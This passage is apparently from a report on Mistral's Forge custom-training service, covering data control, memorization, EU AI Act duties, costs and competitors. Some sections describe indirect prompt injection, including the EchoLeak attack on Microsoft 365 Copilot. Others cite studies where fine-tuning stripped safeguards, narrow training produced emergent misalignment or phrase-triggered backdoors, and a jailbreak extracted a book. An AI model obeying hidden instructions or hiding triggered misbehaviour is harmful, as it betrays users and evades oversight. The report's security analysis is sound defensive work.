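Mistral has published much more about a similar project that apparently involved no custom training. Mistral AI's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes how AI agents helped a European energy company move 40,000 of 300,000 lines from Fortran 77 to C++. Mistral first built a test system that compared the old and new programs' numerical output. Agents working alone then wrote code that ran but kept the old structure. A more organized team of agents wrote better code but got stuck on bugs. The project succeeded once people approved each design and reviewed the code.

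Fortran is a public language that general models already know, so this doesn't prove that Ericsson could manage without training a model. But Ericsson could use the same kind of test system to compare a general model's translations with the customized Codestral's.

The hedge fund project has the least public detail. According to Salamanca, Mistral helped an unnamed fund write its own benchmarks and then used reinforcement learning to train a model to do better on them. She said the model gave the fund a competitive edge. Mistral has not said which base model it used, how large the gain was or whether the fund kept some tasks for testing only.

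### Results that may not come from Forge

Mistral's other customers also report results, which are easy to mistake for Forge results. Mistral AI's *Bringing customers to the frontier* lists 42 customer stories, but its short descriptions mention Forge only for DSO and HTX. Some of the other customers may also have used Forge, since the Academy's entry doesn't mention it even though the Apollo team used it.

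ASML (2026) reports that in early pilots with Mistral, AI found certain faults in ASML's machines more than 70% faster and as accurately as engineers did. ASML doesn't mention Forge or say whether anyone trained a model for the task. A general model that searches error logs and service records might do the same job. ASML also has a financial interest in Mistral, having invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company.

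The European Space Agency (ESA) has at least two language model projects. The IT company DXC built ESA a secure AI platform on Mistral models, according to the Slovak organization ITAPA. ESA's *Earth Virtual Expert (EVE)* presents an assistant for questions about satellite observation of the Earth and names Pi School as the developer. Neither description mentions Forge, so it is unclear what ESA has done as an early Forge partner. For TotalEnergies, Mistral's list mentions only help with the company's "multi-energy strategy", which could refer to any of Mistral's products.

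## Who controls the data and the model, and what new risks come with training?

Some customers care about control as well as accuracy. HTX has an isolated network, and the hedge funds won't send their private languages to a cloud service. In its funding announcement, Mistral AI promises control over data, models, computing and the systems in use. The control a Forge customer gets depends on where it trains its model and on the terms in its contract that cover the weights.

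### Training on the customer's own machines

When customers train on their own clusters, "we don't see anything of it", Salamanca told VentureBeat. This is plausible, because training software doesn't need to send documents anywhere. But any Mistral scientists on the customer's team would almost certainly need to look at a dataset to fix it, so the pump maker would have to decide which files they may open.

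Mistral's standard terms for software on customers' machines also let it audit a customer once a year with ten business days' notice (Mistral AI, 2026). The customer must give Mistral access to its premises and computer systems, and the audit right lasts until a year after the contract ends. Mistral also owns the anonymized or aggregated statistics it compiles on usage and performance. These terms don't let Mistral copy the training data, but a defence laboratory would probably want different ones.

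If training runs on Mistral's machines, the customer's data leaves the company. Under Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum*, the customer remains responsible for personal data and Mistral processes it on the customer's behalf. Mistral may also train its own models on that data unless the customer has opted out or uses a product that is opted out by default. A Forge customer should get its opt-out in writing.

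### Who owns the trained weights?

Mistral promises customers ownership in its marketing. Its home page is titled "Frontier Open Models You Own", and Mistral AI's *Cloudera and Mistral Partner for Sovereign Enterprise AI* says that customers keep ownership of their data and "the resulting intelligence".

Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover products that customers get through cloud providers and resellers, are less favorable to the customer. The customer owns its training data and the model's output, but the definition of output excludes weights. Mistral owns its products and all modifications to them, except developments that the customer itself made to customize a product.

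Suppose the pump maker has a LoRA adapter trained under these terms. It probably owns the adapter if it did the training itself, but may not if one of Mistral's scientists did. When the contract ends, the pump maker has seven days to destroy every copy of the customized model. This can happen through no fault of its own, for example if Mistral and the cloud provider stop working together. If the base model was Small 4, the company could download the public version and attach the adapter to it, but the adapter would be useless if the base model was confidential.

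These terms don't govern Forge contracts signed directly with Mistral, which are private and may be better. *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that Mistral has updated its general terms to add lists of what customers can and cannot export, and a section on customers' responsibilities for custom models. Before signing, the pump maker should check that it can keep, run and retrain the weights after the contract ends, whoever produced them.

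A company's control over its model also depends on the base model's licence. One of Mistral AI's open-weight licences does not allow companies with monthly revenue above $20 million to use the model or modified versions of it. A manufacturer with $300 million in annual sales would need a commercial licence to use such a model, even if it did all the training itself.

Holding the weights protects a company from forced model updates, but not from changes to the contract. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI commercial terms* (2026), customers could once object to a material change and keep the old terms for up to 12 months. Since 25 September 2026, for most kinds of change, a customer that objects has to stop using the service before the change takes effect.

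### The same control without training

A company that downloads an open-weight model controls its version even without training it. If the pump maker ran Small 4 and a search index on its own machines, no document would leave the building either. Small 4's Apache licence has no end date and gives Mistral no right to audit. On these points, an untrained model with retrieval gives the company at least as much control as Forge does, and more than the partner terms would.

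Forge gives a company more control over what the model has learned, which matters most for skills such as the private controller language. But training also puts the company's data into the weights, where it is harder to manage than in an index.

### How much training text can resurface

A model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered more than 600 such passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these appeared in only one training document. Carlini and colleagues later found that a model with 6 billion weights had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

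Newer models can reproduce far longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to output about 96% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% without a bypass. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

These figures overstate the risk for a single repair report, because a famous novel appears in training data many times, in full and in quotations. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The forty copies of a manual in the pump maker's archive are therefore a privacy problem as well as a quality problem. If a fact is secret, the hundreds of synthetic rewrites that help a model learn it are a privacy problem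 too.

Even a small adapter may be able to store a company's examples. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If this also holds for LoRA, an adapter with 44 million weights could store about 20 megabytes, ten times the size of the pump maker's 2,000 approved answers.

A user can also make a leak more likely by asking repeatedly. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing a customer's name each time someone asks, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. Output filters can catch exact copies, but they often miss translations and paraphrases.

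### Permissions for each user and document

The pump maker can attach an access list to each document in an index. When a dealer asks about a pump, the search program skips design notes that only engineers may read, so those notes never reach the model. This protection depends on the lists being correct, so if someone has shared a confidential folder with the whole company, the search program will retrieve its documents for any employee.

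Weights have no access lists, so once the design notes are in the training data, they affect the same weights used to answer the dealer. On its custom training page, Mistral AI offers to "condition behavior by role", which could include training the model to refuse dealers' questions about designs. But a cleverly worded question may get around a learned refusal.

Firmly separating what different users can learn from the model requires separate weights. The company could train one model on documents that everyone may see and a second, for engineers only, on those documents and the design notes. This becomes impractical as permissions multiply. If users may have access to any combination of ten restricted collections, the company could need up to 1,024 models.

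Modular models may help a company control access to the data it trains on. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI presented FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts design in which each data owner trains its own expert separately. The operator can then leave an expert out when the model answers, without retraining. A company could use this to separate a few large collections, but not to set permissions for ten million individual documents.

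### Deleting a record

A former technician might ask the pump maker to delete their name from its repair reports. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure in many situations. With RAG, the company deletes or edits the reports and updates the index. It also has to remove the lists of numbers used for vector search, because they can reveal the text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from such lists.

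As with the outdated 2009 manuals, deleting the reports doesn't change a model already trained on them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge case by case how likely someone is to be able to extract the data, and they can order a company to retrain or delete a model trained unlawfully.

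The sure way to remove a record is again to retrain the model from a checkpoint that predates it. This takes about 170 GPU-hours for Small 4, so a company could do it occasionally, but not for every request. It could collect requests and leave the records out of the next scheduled version, using a filter to block the names until then. Removing names before the first training run is much easier.

Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining. A simple version trains the finished model to minimize

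L = L_keep − λ × L_forget

L_keep is the usual loss on text the model should retain, L_forget is the loss on the text to be removed, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model less likely to predict the unwanted text. If λ is too large, the model gets worse at everything else.

Unlearning often hides information instead of removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to 4 bits per weight, the figure rose to 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them mostly reversed it. The pump maker might well compress its model this way to save memory, and bring the technician's name back.

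Deeb and Roger (2024) tried a different attack. They retrained supposedly cleaned models on some of the removed facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other removed facts. Unlearning may still make accidental disclosure less likely, but a company shouldn't tell a regulator that the data is gone on the basis of unlearning alone.

### Instructions hidden in documents

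Retrieval has its own security weakness, called indirect prompt injection. A language model receives the technician's question and the retrieved text as one stream of tokens, and it may follow an instruction that appears in the text. For example, a supplier's PDF might contain an instruction in white letters to recommend only that supplier's seals.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed such a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and send confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

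A company can reduce the danger by indexing only trusted sources, stopping the model from loading outside links and requiring a person to approve orders or messages. Training doesn't remove the danger if the model also reads emails or searches documents, as most agents do. Training also creates a similar risk, since anyone who can slip text into the training data may be able to change the model's behaviour.

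### How tuning can weaken safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can weaken this even if nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless sets of instructions (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). After training on one such set, the share of harmful requests answered rose from about 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16% for a small Llama 2 model. Training on only ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

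Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. In a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

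The team also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user said it was for a security class. That model showed no such change, so the code alone wasn't the cause. One explanation is that the original examples look like the work of someone who deceives users, and training strengthens that character in general. In another test, the team used examples that were insecure only when the request contained a certain phrase. This model seemed normal until the phrase appeared, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

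Training data other than code can cause the same effect, even in small models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even one with half a billion weights was affected. The effect may be easy to reverse. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour in a model they had misaligned this way.

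These experiments used datasets of mostly or entirely bad examples, but most repair reports in the pump maker's archive describe sensible work. A small fine-tuning set drawn from one careless workshop, where technicians routinely bypassed the safety lockout, would be more like the datasets in the experiments. The company can't assume that training on such examples would affect only the model's answers about lockouts.

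RAG can also weaken safeguards. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared 11 models with and without retrieved documents. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with retrieval, and even safe documents could lead to unsafe answers. But retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the company can undo the effect by disconnecting the index.

### Tests the customer has to run

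The pump maker can't leave these risks to Mistral. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral's commercial terms offer the products "as is" and limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under the partner terms, Mistral covers copyright and similar claims against its products, but not claims arising from the customer's training data or from changes others made to the model.

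To test for memorization, the company can plant invented records in the training data, some once and others 10 or 100 times. After training, it gives the model the beginning of each record and counts how many the model completes. If the model completes none of 100 records that were planted once, the true rate for such records could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The company should repeat the test after compressing the model, and with questions an attacker would ask.

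To check whether training has weakened the model's safeguards, the company needs to test it with the same set of harmful requests before and after training, in every language its staff use. It should also ask open questions unrelated to pumps, because a test of repair advice would not have revealed the changes that Betley's team found. The drift checks on live answers described earlier can catch some of the problems these tests miss.

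The contract may bar a customer from attacking its own model to test it. The partner terms forbid "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of Mistral's products and any attempt to bypass their safety mechanisms, so a customer should get written permission first.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organization that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

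In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who counts as a provider. Under these guidelines, a model is usually considered general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (about 69,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. It must also be able to do a wide range of tasks, so a large model that only forecasts pump pressure would not qualify.

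A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties, such as documenting the new training data, then cover only the modification. If the company can't determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A higher threshold applies if the original is one of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

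| Project | Operations | Likely status under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Small 4 on 2,000 examples, three passes | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Not a model provider |
| Continued pre-training of Small 4, one pass over the archive | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | Not a model provider |
| The same with Medium 3.5 | 5.1 × 10²¹ | Not a model provider |
| A run like HTX's, on a trillion tokens | 7.4 × 10²³ | Depends on the base model |
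| 7 billion weights from scratch, 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | Below the general-purpose threshold |
| 7 billion weights from scratch, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²³ | Provider of a general-purpose model |

The typical Forge project is therefore far below the limit. When the number of active weights stays the same, the one-third rule only requires comparing token counts. A European company that repeated HTX's main run would become a provider if Mistral had trained the base on fewer than three trillion tokens. If the company could not estimate that number, the fallback limit would apply, and the run would be more than twenty times that limit.

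Purely internal use may be exempt if the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that helps the pump maker's technicians serve customers might not qualify. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Other duties depend on what a system does, regardless of how much training it had. If a water utility used the pump model as a safety component of its supply network, the system could count as high-risk, and so could an off-the-shelf model with RAG used the same way. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so the utility would need to check the current deadline.

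Mistral's contracts leave these duties with the customer. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) state that Mistral is not the provider of a product made by modifying its models, even when someone else modifies them for the customer. If Mistral classifies the base model as posing systemic risk, the customer must report serious incidents to Mistral within 48 hours and cooperate on safety measures. Mistral can also withdraw such a model if it judges the risk unacceptable, so the customer should settle in advance what would happen to its own trained version.

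## What does each route cost, and who sells something similar?

Mistral has not published a price for Forge, but Salamanca told VentureBeat how the charges work. The customer pays a licence fee for the platform and can also pay for data pipeline services and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work with the customer's team. A customer that trains on its own GPUs pays Mistral nothing for computing.

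In March 2026, Futurum asked whether Mistral would bill by usage or rely on "more opaque enterprise contracts". So far, Mistral seems to rely on enterprise contracts. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a similar product called Nova Forge. At launch, AWS told CNBC it would cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). AWS still charges an annual subscription but shows the current price only in its customer console.

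### The price of computing

In late November 2026, an H100 GPU rented for an average of about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer H200 and B200 rented for $6.88 and $9.52. A company that rents at list price may pay more than these averages. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price of an H100 at $3.53 in mid-October, compared with $2.74 for completed rentals.

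The costs in the table are the GPU-hours estimated in earlier sections multiplied by the $2.95 price. The first row assumes an embedding model with 300 million weights, and the second assumes an hour on a server with eight chips.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing 10 million documents for vector search | 3 | $10 |
| LoRA tune of Small 4 on 2,000 examples | 8 | $24 |
| Continued pre-training of Small 4, one pass over 6.7 billion tokens | 170 | $500 |
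| The same with Medium 3.5 | 3,600 | $11,000 |
| 7 billion weights from scratch, 15 trillion tokens | 440,000 | $1.3 million |
| HTX's main run, a trillion tokens | 510,000 | $1.5 million |

Each figure covers one run that works the first time. Replay text, failed runs and slow communication between chips can easily multiply it.

Training a frontier model from scratch costs far more. Franzen reported that Mistral trained Large 4 this way on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs in roughly two months. That is about 5.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $55 million at the B200 price. Mistral used its own data centres, so its actual cost was probably different. A company that starts from Large 4's weights avoids that expense, though it may have to pay for a licence.

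### A first-year budget for four routes

Computing is only part of the cost. The next table shows an estimated full budget for the company with 10 million documents, assuming each skilled employee costs $20,000 a month. The amounts of labour are also assumptions, and a real project could need half or twice as much.

| | RAG | LoRA tune | Continued pre-training | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
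| Data work | $120,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 |
| Other staff | $120,000 | $60,000 | $480,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Computing to build it | Under $100 | $1,200 | $10,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Serving for a year | $103,000 | $103,000 | $103,000 | $26,000 |
| **First year** | **$343,000** | **$284,000** | **$953,000** | **$5,700,000** |
| Each later update | $40,000 a year | $60,000 | $425,000 | $2,900,000 |

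The first three routes use Small 4, which runs all year on four H100s. The model trained from scratch has 7 billion weights and fits on one chip. The totals exclude Forge's fees.

The main cost of RAG is labour. Half goes on extracting text, removing old versions and setting permissions, and the rest on building and testing the search. Later updates are cheap because the company only has to maintain the index.

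Writing and checking the example answers is the largest cost of the LoRA tune. If an engineer needs half an hour for each one, 2,000 examples take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's time. Computing costs $1,200 for 50 training runs, so cheaper chips would save little.

Most of the cost of continued pre-training is also labour. The budget covers a year and a half of data work, including example answers for post-training, and four specialists for six months. Twenty runs on Small 4 account for about 1% of the total. With Medium 3.5, those runs would cost $212,000, and serving would cost about twice as much if the model ran on eight H100s.

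Based on these figures, Mistral's free computing matters little, because the customer already pays for its own GPUs and computing is a small part of the project. The embedded scientists could matter much more. At a hypothetical rate of $50,000 a month each, two scientists would cost $600,000 over six months. That might still be good value if they kept the project from failing, since most companies don't employ anyone who has trained a large model.

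Generating synthetic text can also cost more than training on it. Suppose the pump maker picks 200 manuals of 100,000 tokens each and, as in the EntiGraph experiment, generates 350 tokens for every original one, for a total of 7 billion. Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* lists Mistral Large 3, an older model, at $1.50 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million input tokens. The output would cost $10,500, and if the model needed two input tokens for every output token, the input would add $7,000. Training Small 4 on this text would cost about $500.

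Computing is a large share of the budget only for training from scratch, at about 45% in this estimate. The estimate doubles the cost of the final run to allow for trials and failures. It also includes ten specialists for a year, who cost nearly as much as the chips.

### How the number of questions changes the answer

Training is mostly a one-time cost, while retrieval adds a little to the cost of every question. Adding eight 512-token passages to the input costs about $0.002 per question at Large 3's price. A basic question with 1,600 input tokens and a 400-token answer costs $0.0014.

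| Questions a day | Basic questions through the API, per year | Extra for retrieved passages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $510 | $750 |
| 10,000 | $5,100 | $7,500 |
| 100,000 | $51,000 | $75,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $510,000 | $750,000 |

A company that spent $850,000 training a model on its documents so that it could drop retrieval would save $7,500 a year at 10,000 questions a day. At a million questions a day, it would save $750,000 a year and recover the training cost in a little over a year. But in Han's experiment, trained models did best when they also used retrieval, and a company that keeps retrieval doesn't get this saving.

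Retrieval costs more when an agent searches repeatedly. If an agent processes 100,000 tokens for each question, the input costs $0.05, or about $180,000 a year at 10,000 questions a day. A trained model that needed fewer searches could save much of that.

The API is also cheaper than a private server at low volumes. At 10,000 questions a day with retrieval, it costs about $12,600 a year, compared with $103,000 for four H100s. The two cost the same at about 82,000 questions a day, if the server can handle that many. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* lists Small 4 on two H200s for $10, apparently per hour, or $88,000 a year, which is in line with the server estimate.

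A private server is expensive mainly because it is idle most of the time. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running open-weight models on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens when the chips are fully used. At 10,000 questions a day, the pump maker's server would produce only 1.5 billion output tokens a year, at about $71 per million.

Companies that use expensive closed models break even on self-hosting at a lower volume. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, calculated that self-hosting becomes cheaper than the GPT-6 or Claude Opus 4.8 API at 16 to 108 million tokens a day, depending on the model and hardware. At 2,000 tokens per question, that is 8,000 to 54,000 questions a day. Ornn found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model costs about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed one.

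These savings come from switching to an open-weight model, though sellers of custom training can easily attribute them to the training. A company gets the same savings without any training if the untrained model is good enough. Training is responsible for the savings only when it lets a cheap model do work that would otherwise need an expensive one.

### Who else sells custom training

The table compares the main alternatives by how deeply a customer can change the model, where the training runs and who ends up with the weights.

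| Product | Deepest training offered | Where it runs | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Forge | Pre-training | Mistral's or the customer's machines | Depends on the contract |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Continued pre-training from early checkpoints | AWS | They stay in the customer's AWS account |
| Google and Microsoft, for closed models | Managed fine-tuning | Their own clouds | The provider |
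| OpenAI | Fine-tuning, for existing customers only | OpenAI's machines | OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines' Tinker | LoRA, with the customer's own training program | Thinking Machines' machines | The customer can download them |
| Nvidia's NeMo and other open-source tools | Training from scratch | Anywhere | The customer |

Amazon is the closest competitor. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a service that gives customers checkpoints from different phases of Nova model training and lets them mix Amazon's training data with their own at every stage. Open-weight models usually come without intermediate checkpoints or the developer's training data.

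During reinforcement learning, Nova Forge can send the model's attempts to an environment that the customer runs, such as a physics simulator. The pump maker could use its copy of the parts-ordering system. Most services accept only a short scoring program, according to AWS.

A company that left AWS would probably have to leave its custom Nova model behind. AWS promises that "every model you build stays yours", but Info-Tech Research Group points out that a custom Nova model runs as a private service inside AWS, and that AWS's documentation describes no way to export the weights. AWS also trains open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma for customers, which should be easier to move.

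OpenAI is leaving this market. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed fine-tuning to new organizations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to customers that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days. The page gives 23 October as the removal date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Customers can't run these models elsewhere because OpenAI never gave them the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only GPT-4.1 models for that method, and they are several generations old.

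*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google still offered managed tuning of Gemini, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry also offers customization. On all three clouds, a customer with its own specialists can instead rent GPUs and train an open-weight model with any software it chooses.

Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, is designed for such specialists. The customer writes the training program, including the loss and the rewards, and Thinking Machines runs it across many chips. Tinker supported only LoRA at launch, so it is better suited to teaching a model new behaviour than to teaching it the contents of an archive.

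NeMo is Nvidia's set of tools for preparing data and training models, much of it open source. It covers roughly the same steps as Mistral Forge and also runs in a closed data centre, but it doesn't include Mistral's recipes or data. Hugging Face's TRL is a simpler choice for post-training. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has a new competing product that is also called Forge. CoreWeave (2026) advertises it as open to any model, framework or cloud.

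### Can the big clouds go as deep?

Salamanca told VentureBeat that the largest cloud companies' tools are limited because they run only in the cloud and most offer simplified interfaces without the control that serious training requires.

She is right about location in the case of Nova Forge. It runs on AWS, so a defence laboratory with an isolated network can't use it. But the laboratory could also run NeMo or other open-source tools on that network, so Mistral's advantage there is its help and recipes.

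Her point about depth no longer applied to Amazon when she made it, because Nova Forge had been on sale for more than three months, with early checkpoints, continued pre-training and reinforcement learning. Mistral Forge goes deeper in one respect, since Mistral also offers to design and train new models, while Nova Forge always starts from Amazon's. Few customers are likely to need a new model.

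Amazon's customers have also published more figures than Ericsson has for similar work. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, used Nova Forge to train the small Nova 2 Lite model on its private code. It says the trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 at writing new code. But GlobalFoundries didn't say whether it included its manuals or code in Claude's input, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

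Salamanca also claimed that no competitor sells embedded scientists alongside a training platform. OpenAI's *Custom Models* describes an earlier programme in which a dedicated group of OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 models for selected organizations and could change every step of the process. The programme was for customers with billions of tokens of their own data. CoreWeave now advertises embedded engineers for robotics and other physical AI.

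### What analysts doubted, and what has happened since

Futurum called Forge's market "real but narrow" and named drug research, chip design, specialized legal analysis and classified defence work as good candidates. Customer service, the most popular use of generative AI in its survey, needs only a general model with good prompts or light fine-tuning. Futurum thought Forge would have to show that its model quality per dollar of training compares well with that of fine-tuned versions of GPT or Gemini.

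eWeek cited a Computerworld report in which analysts doubted the timing. Faisal Kawoosa, founder of the research firm Techarc, expected companies to experiment but expected no serious deployments for at least two years.

Mistral responds to the doubts about data by offering pipeline tools and its scientists. Futurum granted that the tools make a project easier to start, but someone still has to decide which documents are correct and who may use them. Salamanca herself said a customer needs good data and "a good amount" of it, which excludes many companies.

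Forrester is more optimistic in *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen*. It expects companies with the largest and most distinctive data to benefit most, and sees a use for custom models at remote sites with poor connections to the cloud. But it advises buyers to compare the lifetime cost of a tuned model with that of RAG or an agent.

Mistral has gained customers and partners since then, but it is hard to tell how many use Forge. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with Cloudera, whose software manages 30 exabytes of customers' data. Mistral says the two companies will offer custom training on that data, but the announcement doesn't mention Forge or name a customer that has signed up. In December, Mistral wrote that ten leading companies in cars, aerospace, chips and manufacturing had chosen it during 2026 for AI in engineering, though these deals may cover any of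 its products.

The figure of more than 100 custom models in production suggests Kawoosa was too pessimistic about custom models in general. It doesn't show the same for Forge, because some of those models may be small fine-tunes or older than the platform.

### Will better general models arrive before the investment pays off?

The most serious financial objection to custom training is that general models improve quickly, so a custom model may lose its lead before it earns back its cost. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it closed its fine-tuning service. In an email that Sawers quotes, it told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so prompts are now "cheaper and faster" and fewer uses require fine-tuning. OpenAI benefits from this view because it sells general models, but it also gave up a product by closing the service.

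A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a custom model is initially worth B dollars a year more than the best general alternative, and this advantage shrinks steadily to zero over T years. The total benefit is then B × T / 2. Setting it equal to the cost of building the model gives the smallest B that breaks even:

| How long the advantage lasts | LoRA tune ($180,000) | Continued pre-training ($850,000) | From scratch ($5.7 million) |
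|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | $620,000 a year | $2.9 million a year | $20 million a year |
| 3 years | $120,000 a year | $570,000 a year | $3.8 million a year |

Thomson Reuters estimated its own lead at up to seven months. At 10,000 questions a day, continued pre-training would break even in seven months if each answer were worth about 80 cents more than a general model's. If the lead lasted three years, 16 cents more per answer would be enough.

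The company could keep its lead by retraining on a new base model every seven months. At $425,000 each time, that would cost about $730,000 a year. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, said that a few elite companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train continuously and more than ever, while everyone else has moved to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model they don't train.

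A custom model's advantage should last longest when it comes from private or rare data, such as the pump maker's controller language. If the model is better because it follows a format or reasons more carefully, the next general model may well catch up.

Starting from a suitable base model also puts less money at risk. Mistral reports that adapting its crash model to finer detail than it had seen in training took one-eighteenth as much data as training a model from scratch. The data comes from simulations that each take hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, so needing less of it saves considerable computing time.

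Apollo's final training run would cost even less, about $200 at $2.95 an hour. The Academy's team spent far more on preparing texts and designing tests, but it can reuse those texts and tests if a better base model comes out.
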